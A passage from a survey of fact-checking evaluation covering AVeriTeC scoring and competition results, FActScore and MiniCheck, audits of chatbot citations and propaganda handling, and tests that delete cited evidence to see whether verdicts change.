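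Many web pages can contain the same fact, so the score can't depend on finding exactly the same sentence. Schlichtkrull and colleagues first measured the match with METEOR, which compares the words of two texts. A program paired the system's questions and answers with the annotators' in the way that gave the highest total, then divided by the number of annotators' pairs:

$$s(\hat{E},E)=\frac{1}{|E|}\max_{X}\sum_{\hat{e}\in\hat{E}}\sum_{e\in E}\text{METEOR}(\hat{e},e)\,X(\hat{e},e)$$

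*X* is 1 for two texts that the program pairs and 0 otherwise. The threshold was 0.25.

Two good researchers may choose different evidence for the same claim. To check a claim about drinking in South Africa, one annotator found that the country ranked ninth of 53 African countries in 2016, while another found that average consumption was 7.1 litres per person. Both facts are useful, but they share few words. When two groups of annotators researched the same 100 claims, their questions and answers scored only 0.22 against each other on average, so a typical human researcher would have missed the threshold.

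The first AVeriTeC competition exposed further weaknesses in the scoring. In *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues (2024) added two copies of every question to their baseline's output, which raised its AVeriTeC score by half a point without adding any information. One piece of evidence scored well because its wording resembled the reference, although its numbers contradicted the reference. When people rated the evidence for coverage of the reference and relevance to the claim, the METEOR scores barely correlated with either rating.

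For the 2025 competition, the organisers switched to part of a newer measure. Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2024), in *Ev2R*, have a language model split both sets of evidence into atomic facts, short statements that a program can compare one at a time, an idea they took from FActScore, a method for scoring chatbot answers. With *A* for the set of facts in each, the two basic measures are:

$$s_{\text{prec}}=\frac{1}{|A_{\hat{E}}|}\sum_{a\in A_{\hat{E}}}\mathbb{1}[a\text{ supported by }E],\qquad s_{\text{recall}}=\frac{1}{|A_E|}\sum_{a\in A_E}\mathbb{1}[a\text{ supported by }\hat{E}]$$

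Precision is the share of the system's facts that the reference supports. Recall is the share of the reference facts that the system's evidence supports. Suppose that the reference for the greenhouse claim has three facts (the 2007 total, the 2017 total and the rise in 2018), and that an invented system returns these four:

| Fact returned by the system | Supported by the reference? |
|---|---|
| Gross emissions were 7,371 million tons in 2007. | Yes |
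| Gross emissions were 6,472.3 million tons in 2017. | Yes |
| Several states have their own climate targets. | No |
| Transport is a large source of emissions. | No |

Precision is 2/4, or 0.50, and recall is 2/3, or 0.67. The competition used only recall, with a threshold of 0.5, so this evidence passes. But it omits the rise in 2018, the only fact that counts against the claim. If the system guessed "conflicting evidence", it would get full credit for a verdict that its evidence does not justify. Another system might return official totals for 2005 and 2019, which also bear on the claim, but its recall could be zero.

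The organisers left out precision so that systems would not lose points for including useful background. They also left out a second component of Ev2R, a trained verifier's confidence in the correct verdict given the evidence. Akhtar and colleagues had tested the full measure on evidence from the 2024 competition by correlating its scores with whether human raters reached the reference verdict from that evidence. Recall alone had a correlation of 0.31, well above the METEOR score, which was slightly below zero, but below the full measure with GPT-4o, at 0.50.

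Recall was also more robust than an ordinary METEOR score. Adding a redundant sentence lowered METEOR by 26% but recall by only 0.1%. Removing a significant part of the evidence, which should lower the score, cut METEOR by 31% and recall by 60%.

### Three competitions with different rules

The 2026 competition, described in *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026), moved to claims that combine text with images, such as a photograph with a false caption. It kept the four verdicts and the rule that a verdict counts only with adequate evidence. If the reference evidence includes an image, a model rates how similar the system's image is to it from 0 to 10, and anything below 8 does not count as a match.

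| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (AVerImaTeC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning score | 63% | 33.17% | 54.55% |
| Organisers' baseline | 11% | 20.23% | 11.36% |
| Test claims | about 2,200, text | 1,000, text | 352, text with images |
| Share refuted | about 64% | 71.9% | 78.1% |
| Evidence measure | METEOR | Ev2R recall | Ev2R recall, extended to images |
| Threshold | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Models allowed | any | open models on one 23 GB graphics card, one minute per claim | any |
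| Winner's main model | GPT-4o | Qwen3-14B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |

Each year had a different test, so the 2025 dip in winning scores does not show that systems got worse. The scoring rule alone can change a result substantially. Usmanova and colleagues ran the 2025 winner on older AVeriTeC claims and scored it with METEOR at the 2024 threshold. It reached 53.6%, compared with 33.17% in its own competition. The claims also differed, so the rule may not explain the whole gap. The thresholds also differ in strictness. If the reference has five facts, a system needs three of them to pass at 0.5 but only two at 0.3.

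The limits on model size seem to have mattered less than one might expect. When Akhtar and colleagues replaced Qwen3-14B with the much larger GPT-4o in the 2025 winner's system, the system's score fell to 26.90%. They had not adapted the system to GPT-4o, so one designed around that model might have scored higher.

The 2024 scores may also be too high. The organisers found that the knowledge store for some claims contained human-written fact-checks of those claims, the kind of leak AVeriTeC was supposed to prevent. They later released a version of the store without those fact-checks.

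A date limit on web pages can't remove what a model learned in training. The 2025 claims date from 2024, and Qwen3 was probably trained on text from as late as March 2025. In 2026, only 22 test claims were newer than the winning system's training data. The system scored 72.7% on those claims and 53.3% on the older ones. These scores show no sign that it relied on remembered fact-checks, but 22 claims are too few to rule that out.

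Accuracy can be much higher than the AVeriTeC score, which also requires evidence. *ClaimCheck* (2025) lists accuracies on the 500 development claims, where GPT-4o labelled 53.2% correctly without evidence and the 2024 winner labelled 72.4%. A program that always answered "refuted" would have scored 61.0%. *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (Yoon, Jung and colleagues, 2025) reports an accuracy of 69.2% on development claims for the verifier in the second-placed system. The system's AVeriTeC score on the test set was 27.07%.

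The ranking of systems can also change with the metric. In Usmanova and colleagues' comparison, SANCTUARY, another leading 2025 entry, labelled 70.9% of AVeriTeC claims correctly and the winner 60.6%. On the METEOR-based AVeriTeC score, SANCTUARY got 22.0% and the winner 53.6%. A low score can come from a poor search or a poor verdict, and *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* uses AVeriTeC claims to distinguish the two.

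### How well the scores match people's judgement

The organisers also had people rate some of the evidence. In 2025, six of the seven teams and two volunteers each rated samples from several systems, and no team was assigned its own. After the organisers removed unusable samples and those used as quality checks, 198 ratings remained.

Raters usually found the evidence relevant, giving 79% of the samples one of the top two marks out of five. Coverage of the reference evidence was much lower, with 41% of samples receiving one of the bottom two marks. Low coverage is not always a fault, since a system may have found another good way to check the claim.

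Correlations between the automatic evidence scores and the human ratings were as follows, using Pearson's coefficient, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none:

| | Coverage | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, METEOR and human ratings | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| 2025, Ev2R recall and human ratings | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 2026, Ev2R recall and human ratings | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| 2026, two human raters | 0.52 | 0.58 |

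The change of measure in 2025 clearly helped, but with a correlation of 0.41, the automatic score accounts for only about a sixth of the variation in people's coverage ratings. Some of the disagreement is unavoidable, because the 2026 figures show that two people rating the same evidence also differ. However, the automatic score still agreed with people less than they agreed with each other.

The correlation on coverage was only 0.04 for the winning team of 2026. The team's evidence was all text, while some of the reference evidence included images. Raters often thought the text was enough, but the automatic measure counted the missing images as a mismatch. The team finished only about three claims ahead of the runner-up, so a slightly different treatment of images could have changed the result.

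The automatic scores are more useful for ranking systems than for judging a single piece of evidence. In all three years, they ranked the teams in roughly the same order as the human ratings did.

### Definite verdicts on insufficient evidence

Before rating the evidence in 2025, people chose the verdict that it justified. Akhtar and colleagues then compared their choices with the systems' verdicts. Each row below adds up to 100%, apart from rounding:

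| Verdict a person reached from the evidence | System: refuted | System: supported | System: not enough evidence | System: conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted | 77.23% | 12.87% | 5.94% | 3.96% |
| Supported | 11.76% | 80.39% | 1.96% | 5.88% |
| Not enough evidence | 40.54% | 29.73% | 24.32% | 5.41% |
| Conflicting evidence | 64.71% | 23.53% | 5.88% | 5.88% |

When the evidence pointed clearly one way, the systems usually agreed with the person. When the person found the evidence insufficient, the systems still gave a definite verdict about 70% of the time, answering "refuted" in 40.54% of cases and "supported" in 29.73%. These percentages imply only about 37 such samples, so the exact figure is uncertain. But the 2024 evaluation found a similar total of 72.1%, with 60.3% "refuted" and 11.8% "supported".

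Some of these verdicts may have been correct, since a model could have remembered the answer or guessed "refuted" because most AVeriTeC claims are false. A reader would still see a confident verdict above passages that don't establish it. The comparison can't show whether the system read too much into the passages or ignored them, because nobody changed the evidence to see if the verdict would change.

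### Why systems rarely leave a claim undecided

No system in the 2025 competition scored above 0.1 on claims labelled "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence". The winner scored 0.10 on the first label and 0.06 on the second, compared with 0.40 on refuted claims. It was also weak on supported claims, where it scored 0.18. The best scores in 2024 were 0.31 for "not enough evidence" and 0.21 for "conflicting evidence", but they came from different teams and used the more lenient METEOR rule. In 2026, most scores on both labels were again close to zero. The winner was an exception with 0.29 on conflicting claims, but that is about two claims out of seven.

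The competition gives teams little reason to improve here. In 2025, the two labels together made up 5.9% of the test claims, so a system that never used them could lose at most 5.9 points, while one that used them badly could lose more. In 2024, one team blocked both labels because its language model chose them too often. This was a sensible way to raise the score, but the resulting system can't show readers when the evidence is inadequate. The labels are rare because AVeriTeC takes its claims from published fact-checks, and journalists tend to pick claims that are false or misleading.

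Better evidence helps much more with the "not enough evidence" label than with "conflicting evidence". With the annotators' questions and answers, Schlichtkrull and colleagues' first system had an F1 of 0.59 for "not enough evidence" and 0.15 for "conflicting evidence". With evidence it found itself, the scores were 0.16 and 0.10. An answer such as "No answer could be found" is a strong hint that the evidence is insufficient, and systems that search for themselves rarely return one. Conflict is hard to recognise even with the annotators' evidence, which is less surprising given how debatable the greenhouse verdict is.

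Newer models can be much more cautious, at least in an easier test. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave open models 300 AVeriTeC claims and mixed the annotators' evidence with passages written for other claims. Given only the unrelated passages, the models still gave a definite verdict on 7% to 14% of the claims. That is far below the 70% from 2025, but passages about another claim are easy to recognise as useless. The evidence that people judged insufficient in 2025 was mostly on topic, and FEVER and SciFact had already shown that related but inadequate passages are much harder for verifiers to reject.

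More cautious systems can also give fewer correct verdicts. With the annotators' evidence included, a 9-billion-parameter model gave the right verdict on 186 of the 300 claims, while a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family did so on 156. The larger model declined to decide far more often and was no more accurate when it decided. Pavlíček and colleagues also tested a stricter procedure, in which two model roles propose quotations for and against the claim, a program checks that the quotations are real, and another model judges what each one establishes. A fixed rule then derives the verdict, or returns none. This procedure left almost half of the claims undecided, although most of them had evidence that human annotators had found sufficient. When it reached a verdict, it was right 77% to 81% of the time.

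## Chatbot answers checked against their sources

The benchmarks from FEVER to AVeriTeC give a system one claim at a time. A chatbot's answer to an ordinary question can contain dozens of claims, some right and some wrong, so a single verdict on the whole answer would have little use. Researchers split long answers into small statements and check each one. Many chatbots also link to web pages as evidence, and journalists and fact-checkers have begun to audit those links.

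### Checking a biography fact by fact

Suppose a chatbot writes this biography of an invented architect: "Edith Calloway was an English architect born in Leeds in 1899. She designed Marsh Lane Library, which opened in 1946. It won a national prize."

A checker first splits the text into atomic facts, each with a single piece of information. It then rewrites them so that each makes sense alone. "It won a national prize" becomes "Marsh Lane Library won a national prize", since a search for "it" would find nothing useful. Next, the checker retrieves passages for each fact and predicts whether they support it. Here it finds one page about Calloway and one about the library:

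| Atomic fact | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Edith Calloway was English. | Her page describes her as English. | Supported |
| Edith Calloway was an architect. | Her page gives this profession. | Supported |
| Edith Calloway was born in Leeds. | Her page gives Leeds. | Supported |
| Edith Calloway was born in 1899. | Her page gives 1899. | Supported |
| Edith Calloway designed Marsh Lane Library. | Both pages name her as the designer. | Supported |
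| Marsh Lane Library opened in 1946. | The library admitted its first readers in 1938. | Refuted |
| Marsh Lane Library won a national prize. | Neither page mentions a prize. | Not enough information |

Five of the seven facts have support, so the biography scores 71%. A checker that required every part of a sentence to be right would pass only the first sentence and give a score of 33%.

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) turned this procedure into a measure of how accurate a language model's long answers are. An answer's score is the share of its atomic facts that a knowledge source supports, the same calculation as precision in AVeriTeC's Ev2R measure. A model's FActScore is its average score over the questions it answers, so a model is not penalized for refusing to answer. Min and colleagues assume that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact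 matters equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. They checked biographies against Wikipedia because this comes reasonably close to meeting those assumptions.

FActScore asked three commercial systems for biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages. InstructGPT drafted a list of the atomic facts in each biography, freelancers corrected the list, and other freelancers labelled each fact as supported, not supported or irrelevant.

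| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches the web | No | No | Yes |
| Share of questions answered | 99.5% | 85.8% | 90.7% |
| Atomic facts per biography | 26.3 | 34.7 | 40.8 |
| FActScore | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |

Perplexity could have scored 100% by copying the right Wikipedia page, but it fell 28.5 points short. More than half of that shortfall came from facts that annotators marked as irrelevant rather than wrong, because Perplexity often copied search results that had little to do with the person. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the people became rarer in training text. All three systems made more errors towards the end of a biography.

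Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues built an automatic version that retrieves Wikipedia passages and asks a language model whether each fact is true. The passages made a large difference. Without them, ChatGPT gave its own biographies a score of 90.1%, while human checkers gave them 58.3%.

Min and colleagues report an error of less than two percentage points for the automatic version. This is the error in a system's overall score, where wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected facts can cancel out, so readers can't use it to judge how far to trust the result for one particular date. The low error also depends on choosing the right version of the checker for each system. One version came within 0.4 points of the human score for ChatGPT but was 9.9 points off for Perplexity.

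Later work has mostly kept the method and changed its parts. SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), from 2024, searches the web for evidence. This extends the method to subjects that Wikipedia doesn't cover, but web pages often contradict each other, which breaks the third assumption. *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version of FActScore, which had relied on the commercial InstructGPT to split the text. It keeps all three assumptions. Ev2R added recall, which FActScore doesn't measure.

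### A small model for the checking step

Checking every fact in one of these biographies against five passages takes 130 to 205 predictions. *MiniCheck* (2024) presents a verifier small enough to do this with little computation. It labels a statement as supported or unsupported by a document, and its largest version has 770 million parameters.

Its developers made much of the training data with GPT-4. They split a claim into atomic facts and had GPT-4 write two sentences for each fact that support it only in combination. For the fact that Marsh Lane Library opened in 1938, these might be "The library opened a year after the town hall" and "The town hall opened in 1937". GPT-4 then wrote one document from all the sentences and another from all but one. The first document supports the claim and the second usually doesn't, so, as in VitaminC, the claim alone doesn't reveal the label. A second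 method removed sentences from documents written by people. Together the two methods produced about 14,000 examples, and the developers added 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset.

MiniCheck and GPT-4 were tested on ten datasets with about 13,000 statements in total, most of them from language models' summaries and answers. The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on supported statements and the accuracy on unsupported ones, so guessing scores 50%. MiniCheck scored 74.7% and GPT-4 scored 75.3%. Running the whole test cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4.

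The scores behind these averages vary widely between datasets. On ExpertQA, a set of answers to questions written by experts, MiniCheck scored 59.0% and GPT-4 59.2%, not far above guessing. GPT-4 is now an old model, so matching it is weak evidence of how a small verifier would compare with current models.

The experiments also suggest that statements may not need to be split before they are checked. Splitting raised GPT-4's score by only 0.3 points and doubled the cost, and it lowered MiniCheck's score by 1.4 points. It can still help a search find the right passages, and it can show an editor which part of a sentence to fix, which a single verdict of "unsupported" would not. According to one test sentence, some airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control "but experts disagree". In the source, the expert disagreed about labour but conceded the point about weather.

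### What splitting leaves out

Splitting a sentence into separate claims can change its meaning. If Calloway's biography called her "the first woman to design a library in Leeds", a careless split might produce "Calloway was a woman" and "Calloway designed a library in Leeds". Both could be true even if another woman had designed a library there earlier. A split could also turn "her daughter said the council had cheated her" into "the council cheated Calloway", which presents an accusation as a fact.

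Rewriting each fact so that it can be understood alone can introduce errors, because the model may misread what "it" refers to. In the *MiniCheck* experiments, GPT-4 changed between 11% and 57% of statements at this step, depending on the dataset, without improving the verdicts. An alternative is to skip the rewriting and show the verifier the whole answer, but Niwa and colleagues (2026) saw one open model start to accept almost everything in that setting.

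A set of true facts can also leave a false impression. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that says her father's annulment excluded her from the succession and that her half-brother became king. Every fact is correct, but the text never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. A count of supported atomic facts does not detect such omissions, though AVeriTeC has a verdict for claims that mislead by leaving out context.

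Because all facts count equally, trivial ones can also raise the score. If Calloway's biography added that Leeds is in England and that libraries lend books, its score would rise from 71% to 78%. A human annotator could mark these facts as irrelevant, but FActScore's automatic version only labels facts as true or false.

FActScore and MiniCheck also put "refuted" and "not enough information" into one class. MiniCheck's developers did so because contradictions were rare in their test data. This is reasonable for software that only flags doubtful sentences. But an editor needs separate labels to know whether to correct a claim, as with the library's opening date, or look for more evidence, as with the prize.

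The distinction is also hard to draw when the source doesn't mention a fact. Min and colleagues examined 30 of Perplexity's unsupported facts and classed seven as "page-level contradictions", meaning that Wikipedia would have mentioned the fact if it were true. One was that Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*, which neither her page nor the film's page mentions. The inference is fairly strong for a film role, but much weaker for another fact in this group, that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charities, because Wikipedia could easily have left that out.

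### Links to pages that do not exist

A chatbot that cites its sources saves the checker a search, but the cited page may not exist, may not support the statement, or may support it but be unreliable. If a chatbot claims that Marsh Lane Library opened in 1946, for example, the link might lead to an error message, a page that gives 1938, or a poorly checked website that also gives 1946.

Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports a test of eight AI search tools in early 2025: ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Perplexity Pro, DeepSeek Search, Copilot, Grok 2, Grok 3 and Gemini. Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of the Tow Center for Digital Journalism took extracts from 200 news articles by 20 publishers, choosing extracts for which a Google search returned the original article in its first three results. They then asked each tool for the article's headline,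 publisher, date and web address.

The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Of Grok 3's 200 queries, 154 produced citations that led to error pages. More than half of Gemini's responses also contained invented or broken URLs, which were much less common in the other tools' responses.

Broken links are easy to notice, and software could test for them before a reader sees the answer. A broken link doesn't prove that the rest of the answer is wrong, since Grok sometimes identified the right article but made up its address. A working link to the wrong article is harder to spot, because a reader has to open the page and look for the extract. DeepSeek attributed 115 of its 200 extracts to the wrong source.

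Readers had little way to tell from the wording that an answer was wrong. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 responses. Copilot was more cautious and declined more queries than it answered.

The test asked tools to trace a quotation, which few people do, and ran each query once, so the 60% figure is not the rate of bad citations in everyday answers. The tools have also changed since. But a system that shows evidence has to identify where a passage came from, and in early 2025 most of these tools did that worse than an ordinary search engine.

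### Real pages that do not support the answer

In the biographies that Min and colleagues examined, Perplexity's sentences were about as likely to be right without a citation as with one. Perplexity had attached citations to 36.0% of the supported sentences and 37.6% of the unsupported ones. People may nevertheless take a citation as a sign that somebody has checked the sentence.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) mentions a more recent study of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims. Most of these claims had no citation, which left the reader with no page to check but is less serious than citing a page that contradicts the summary. Only a small share were fabricated. Google responded that its summaries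 sometimes draw on several pages.

An answer can also cite a real publication for something it never published. NPR asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France in 2025 had stayed there illegally. The chatbot attributed the claim to a report in the French magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had published no such report. The claim came from a fake *Le Point* video that pro-Russian websites had spread. Readers who recognised the magazine's name might trust the answer more.

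Support can be partial or out of date as well. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026, and its staff scored the answers on accuracy, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. According to Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehoods about sensitive topics such as asylum support. But models sometimes gave old figures as current, or presented a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as applying everywhere. A genuine government page that covers only England wouldn't support a claim about the whole country.

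Full Fact repeated its questions daily, so it could check whether a chatbot gives the same answer from one day to the next, which the Tow Center could not do with a single run. Full Fact found a handful of clear failures, including a model that abandoned a coherent answer altogether. With 22 questions, the benchmark is a better test of stability over time than of the range of things people ask.

### Accurate citations of unreliable sources

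An entailment check passes any statement that its cited page supports, even if the statement is wrong. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, audited chatbots for this problem before the American midterm elections. Its researchers collected 168 answers to election questions from seven chatbots and looked for citations of partisan websites that imitate local newspapers. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 81 of the answers (48.2%) cited at least one such site. Only one answer identified a site as partisan.

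Two news researchers who presented the audit in *Politico Magazine* wrote that voters "are unknowingly being served partisan talking points" (quoted in Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?*, 2026). The number of citations doesn't quite establish this, because an answer can cite a partisan site only for a fact it reports correctly, such as a candidate's age or a debate date. The lack of disclosure is better evidence of a problem, because a reader who sees what looks like a local paper's name has no reason to be careful. NewsGuard sells reliability labels for news sources, so it has a commercial interest in the finding.

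Forum AI, which evaluates AI systems, put 3,136 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok and obtained 12,542 responses, according to its *Introducing NewsBench*. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that 35% of the answers about foreign policy cited state-controlled media such as China's CGTN or Russia's RT. Such outlets are appropriate sources for a government's official position but poor evidence of what happened in a war. Forum AI also found that 90% of election answers failed, a figure that combines factual errors, bias and choice of sources. Nearly 36% contained a factual error.

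States United's *AI and Elections* found that 12.3% of the 3,481 links AI systems cited in answers to voters' questions went to Wikipedia. Wikipedia was a sensible source for FEVER's claims about actors and cities, but it is less suitable for a filing deadline, on which the state's election office is the authority.

Readers are unlikely to catch these problems themselves because there are so many links to check. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes an analysis of 151,872 answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features, AI Overviews and AI Mode. The answers contained 1,571,181 citations, or about ten each, and few voters would open ten pages, let alone find out who owns each site.

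The choice of questions strongly affects how reliable the sources look. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that when DeVerna and colleagues had models with web search check claims PolitiFact had already checked, nearly 99% of the cited sources were generally credible by NewsGuard's ratings. But the most frequently cited source was PolitiFact itself. A question about a minor local race has no such article to find, and chatbots can end up citing partisan sites instead.

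### When chatbots met foreign propaganda

NPR's July 2026 test with NewsGuard had more favourable results. It covered ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. NewsGuard supplied 15 recent false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them. For each story, the researchers wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, they asked why Ukraine had bombed it, and all six chatbots rejected the premise.

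NPR counted an answer as a successful debunk only if it challenged the story at the start, analysed the premise or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. On average, the chatbots did so about three quarters of the time. NPR also compared them with ordinary search engines, which it counted as failing only when every relevant result on the first page repeated the false story. Even by this lenient standard, the search engines failed more often than the chatbots.

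The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots. Google's debunked most of the stories, Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's came in between. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" responses contained useful context and links.

NewsGuard's own audit a year earlier had found much worse results. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading tools repeated false claims in 35% of cases in August 2025, up from 18% in August 2024. Some had confused established publications with Russian imitations, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). The 2026 result may partly reflect real improvement, but the two tests aren't directly comparable. NPR's test used only neutral and leading questions, while NewsGuard's regular audits also use prompts that imitate people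 trying to produce propaganda, as its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* explains.

NPR's findings are compatible with the September audit of election answers. NPR judged whether an answer reached the right conclusion about a story that NewsGuard had already debunked, while the audit counted partisan sources whether or not the answers were accurate. A chatbot can therefore reach the right conclusions and still cite many partisan sources.

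Poor sources may still lead to wrong conclusions. In NPR's test, state-aligned sources appeared more often in the answers where Claude failed than in its successful ones. This is only a correlation, and a lack of reliable coverage could explain it by making a story harder to debunk and leaving a chatbot with more state media to cite. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools are wrong more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce.

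Publishing a correction doesn't reliably stop chatbots from giving misinformation. Full Fact (2026) asked several models about fake images and false claims circulating online, and received misinformation both before and after it published its own fact-checks.

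## Removing the cited evidence to see whether the verdict changes

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call it "post-rationalization" when a model answers from memory and then cites a page that happens to agree. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations did not reflect real use of the cited document.

Researchers can test whether a verdict depends on the cited evidence by deleting that evidence and running the model again. A verifier that relied on the evidence should then return "not enough information" (NEI).

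### Deleting parts of the reference evidence

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of this kind in *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, using three encoders, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. They tested them on FEVER, VitaminC and HoVer (whose claims need two to four sentences from different Wikipedia articles). A program deleted either a whole sentence of the reference evidence or an optional part of one, such as a date, a number, an adverb or a subordinate clause, and left the rest grammatical. For example, one FEVER claim says the film *Colombiana* was released in October 2001, but the evidence gives 2011. If the year is deleted, the evidence no longer refutes the claim.

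The researchers kept only cases that all three models had got right before the deletion. They sorted these by how the models answered afterwards and took 1,000 cases from each group. Annotators then judged, without using outside knowledge, whether the remaining text was still enough to reach a verdict.

| Models' response to the deletion | Cases | Evidence insufficient, according to annotators |
|---|---|---|
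| All three treated the evidence as sufficient | 1,000 | 430 |
| The models disagreed | 1,000 | 823 |
| All three treated the evidence as insufficient | 1,000 | 972 |

When all three models abstained, they were almost always right to. When all three kept their verdict, they should have abstained in 43% of cases. The 43% isn't the error rate for deletions in general, because the three groups are the same size by design.

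The models detected a missing date in 63% of cases but a missing adverb in only 21%. They also did badly when the evidence for a HoVer claim was missing a whole sentence. Of the 200 such cases in which all three models kept their verdict, 156 no longer had sufficient evidence. For VitaminC the figure was 49 of 200, possibly because training on its paired sentences makes a model more sensitive to small changes.

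Atanasova and colleagues then used examples with deleted evidence as training data. They labelled an example NEI (or "not supported" in HoVer) if the other two models both classified its remaining evidence as insufficient. BERT's macro F1 rose from 58.2 to 75.0 on the altered HoVer cases and from 80.8 to 81.9 on the ordinary HoVer test.

In this experiment, a program chose what to delete from the evidence that annotators had marked. A reader of an explainable system sees the sentences the system cited, which may differ from the ones annotators would mark.

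### Fact-Ablated Evaluation

Deng and colleagues therefore delete whatever the system cites. In their method, Fact-Ablated Evaluation (FAE), a language model reads a claim and a numbered list of sentences, and returns a verdict with the numbers of the sentences it relied on. A program removes those sentences and runs the model again on the same claim, repeating this four times. By the fourth removal, accuracy had mostly levelled off, and some models had begun citing sentence numbers that did not exist.

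An invented run with the claim "Marsh Lane Library opened before 1950" might look like this:

| Round | Verdict | Sentence cited | Does it justify the verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Supported | "The library admitted its first readers in March 1938." | Yes |
| 1 | Supported | "Readers in the library complained about the heating in 1944." | Yes |
| 2 | Supported | "The council approved plans for the library in 1936." | No |
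| 3 | NEI | None | – |

The verdict in round 2 is the kind of failure FAE is supposed to expose. Deng and colleagues saw it with the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London. After the sentence establishing this was deleted, a small Llama model kept its verdict and cited another sentence that did not support the claim. The verdict in round 1 is correct, but it also counts as a failure under FAE, because the ideal system switches to NEI after the first deletion.

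Three metrics summarise a run. If *a*₀ is the accuracy before any deletion and *a*ᵣ the accuracy after round *r*, the share of accuracy that survives is

$$g_r=\frac{a_r}{a_0}$$

Immediate Sensitivity is the share of accuracy lost after the first deletion. End-State Retention is the share lost by the last round (*R* = 4 here), so a high End-State Retention means that little accuracy is left, despite the name.

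$$IS=1-g_1,\qquad ER=1-g_R$$

Ideal Offset averages over all the rounds after the first answer:

$$IO=1-\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}a_r$$

A perfect system would score 100% on all three. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, labelled 87.24% of FEVER claims correctly and had an Immediate Sensitivity of 54.91%. It therefore kept 45.09% of its accuracy, which means it still gave the original correct label for about 39% of the claims (0.4509 × 87.24%) after losing the sentences it had cited. By the fourth round, this had fallen to 19%.

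Ideal Offset is harder to interpret than the other two metrics because it uses plain accuracy, without correcting for the starting accuracy. A model that never changes a verdict after the deletions scores 50 if it starts at 50% accuracy, but 4 if it starts at 96%.

Accuracy could also fall because a model switches from "supported" to "refuted", which would be guessing rather than abstaining. Deng and colleagues found such switches in fewer than 3% of cases for every model.

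### Results on four datasets

The test used only claims that annotators had labelled supported or refuted. Besides FEVER, SciFact and Climate-FEVER, Deng and colleagues used Check-COVID, which pairs claims about COVID-19 with evidence from scientific sources. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Immediate Sensitivity | End-State Retention | Ideal Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
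| FEVER | GPT-4o-mini | 87.24 | 54.91 | 78.21 | 71.27 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.78 | 75.15 | 98.33 | 90.72 |
| | Qwen-2.5-32B | 83.19 | 66.95 | 95.45 | 84.98 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 83.08 | 43.79 | 67.85 | 62.83 |
| SciFact | GPT-4o-mini | 83.44 | 62.84 | 99.07 | 87.06 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 77.44 | 76.26 | 97.81 | 92.05 |
| | Qwen-2.5-32B | 76.33 | 73.56 | 99.83 | 92.32 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.66 | 47.72 | 93.25 | 76.48 |
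| Climate-FEVER | GPT-4o-mini | 65.49 | 75.08 | 96.63 | 92.80 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48.62 | 73.70 | 96.83 | 94.12 |
| | Qwen-2.5-32B | 51.71 | 79.74 | 100 | 96.14 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 69.35 | 37.14 | 72.94 | 70.90 |
| Check-COVID | GPT-4o-mini | 88.60 | 66.33 | 97.43 | 86.32 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 79.94 | 70.86 | 96.39 | 89.20 |
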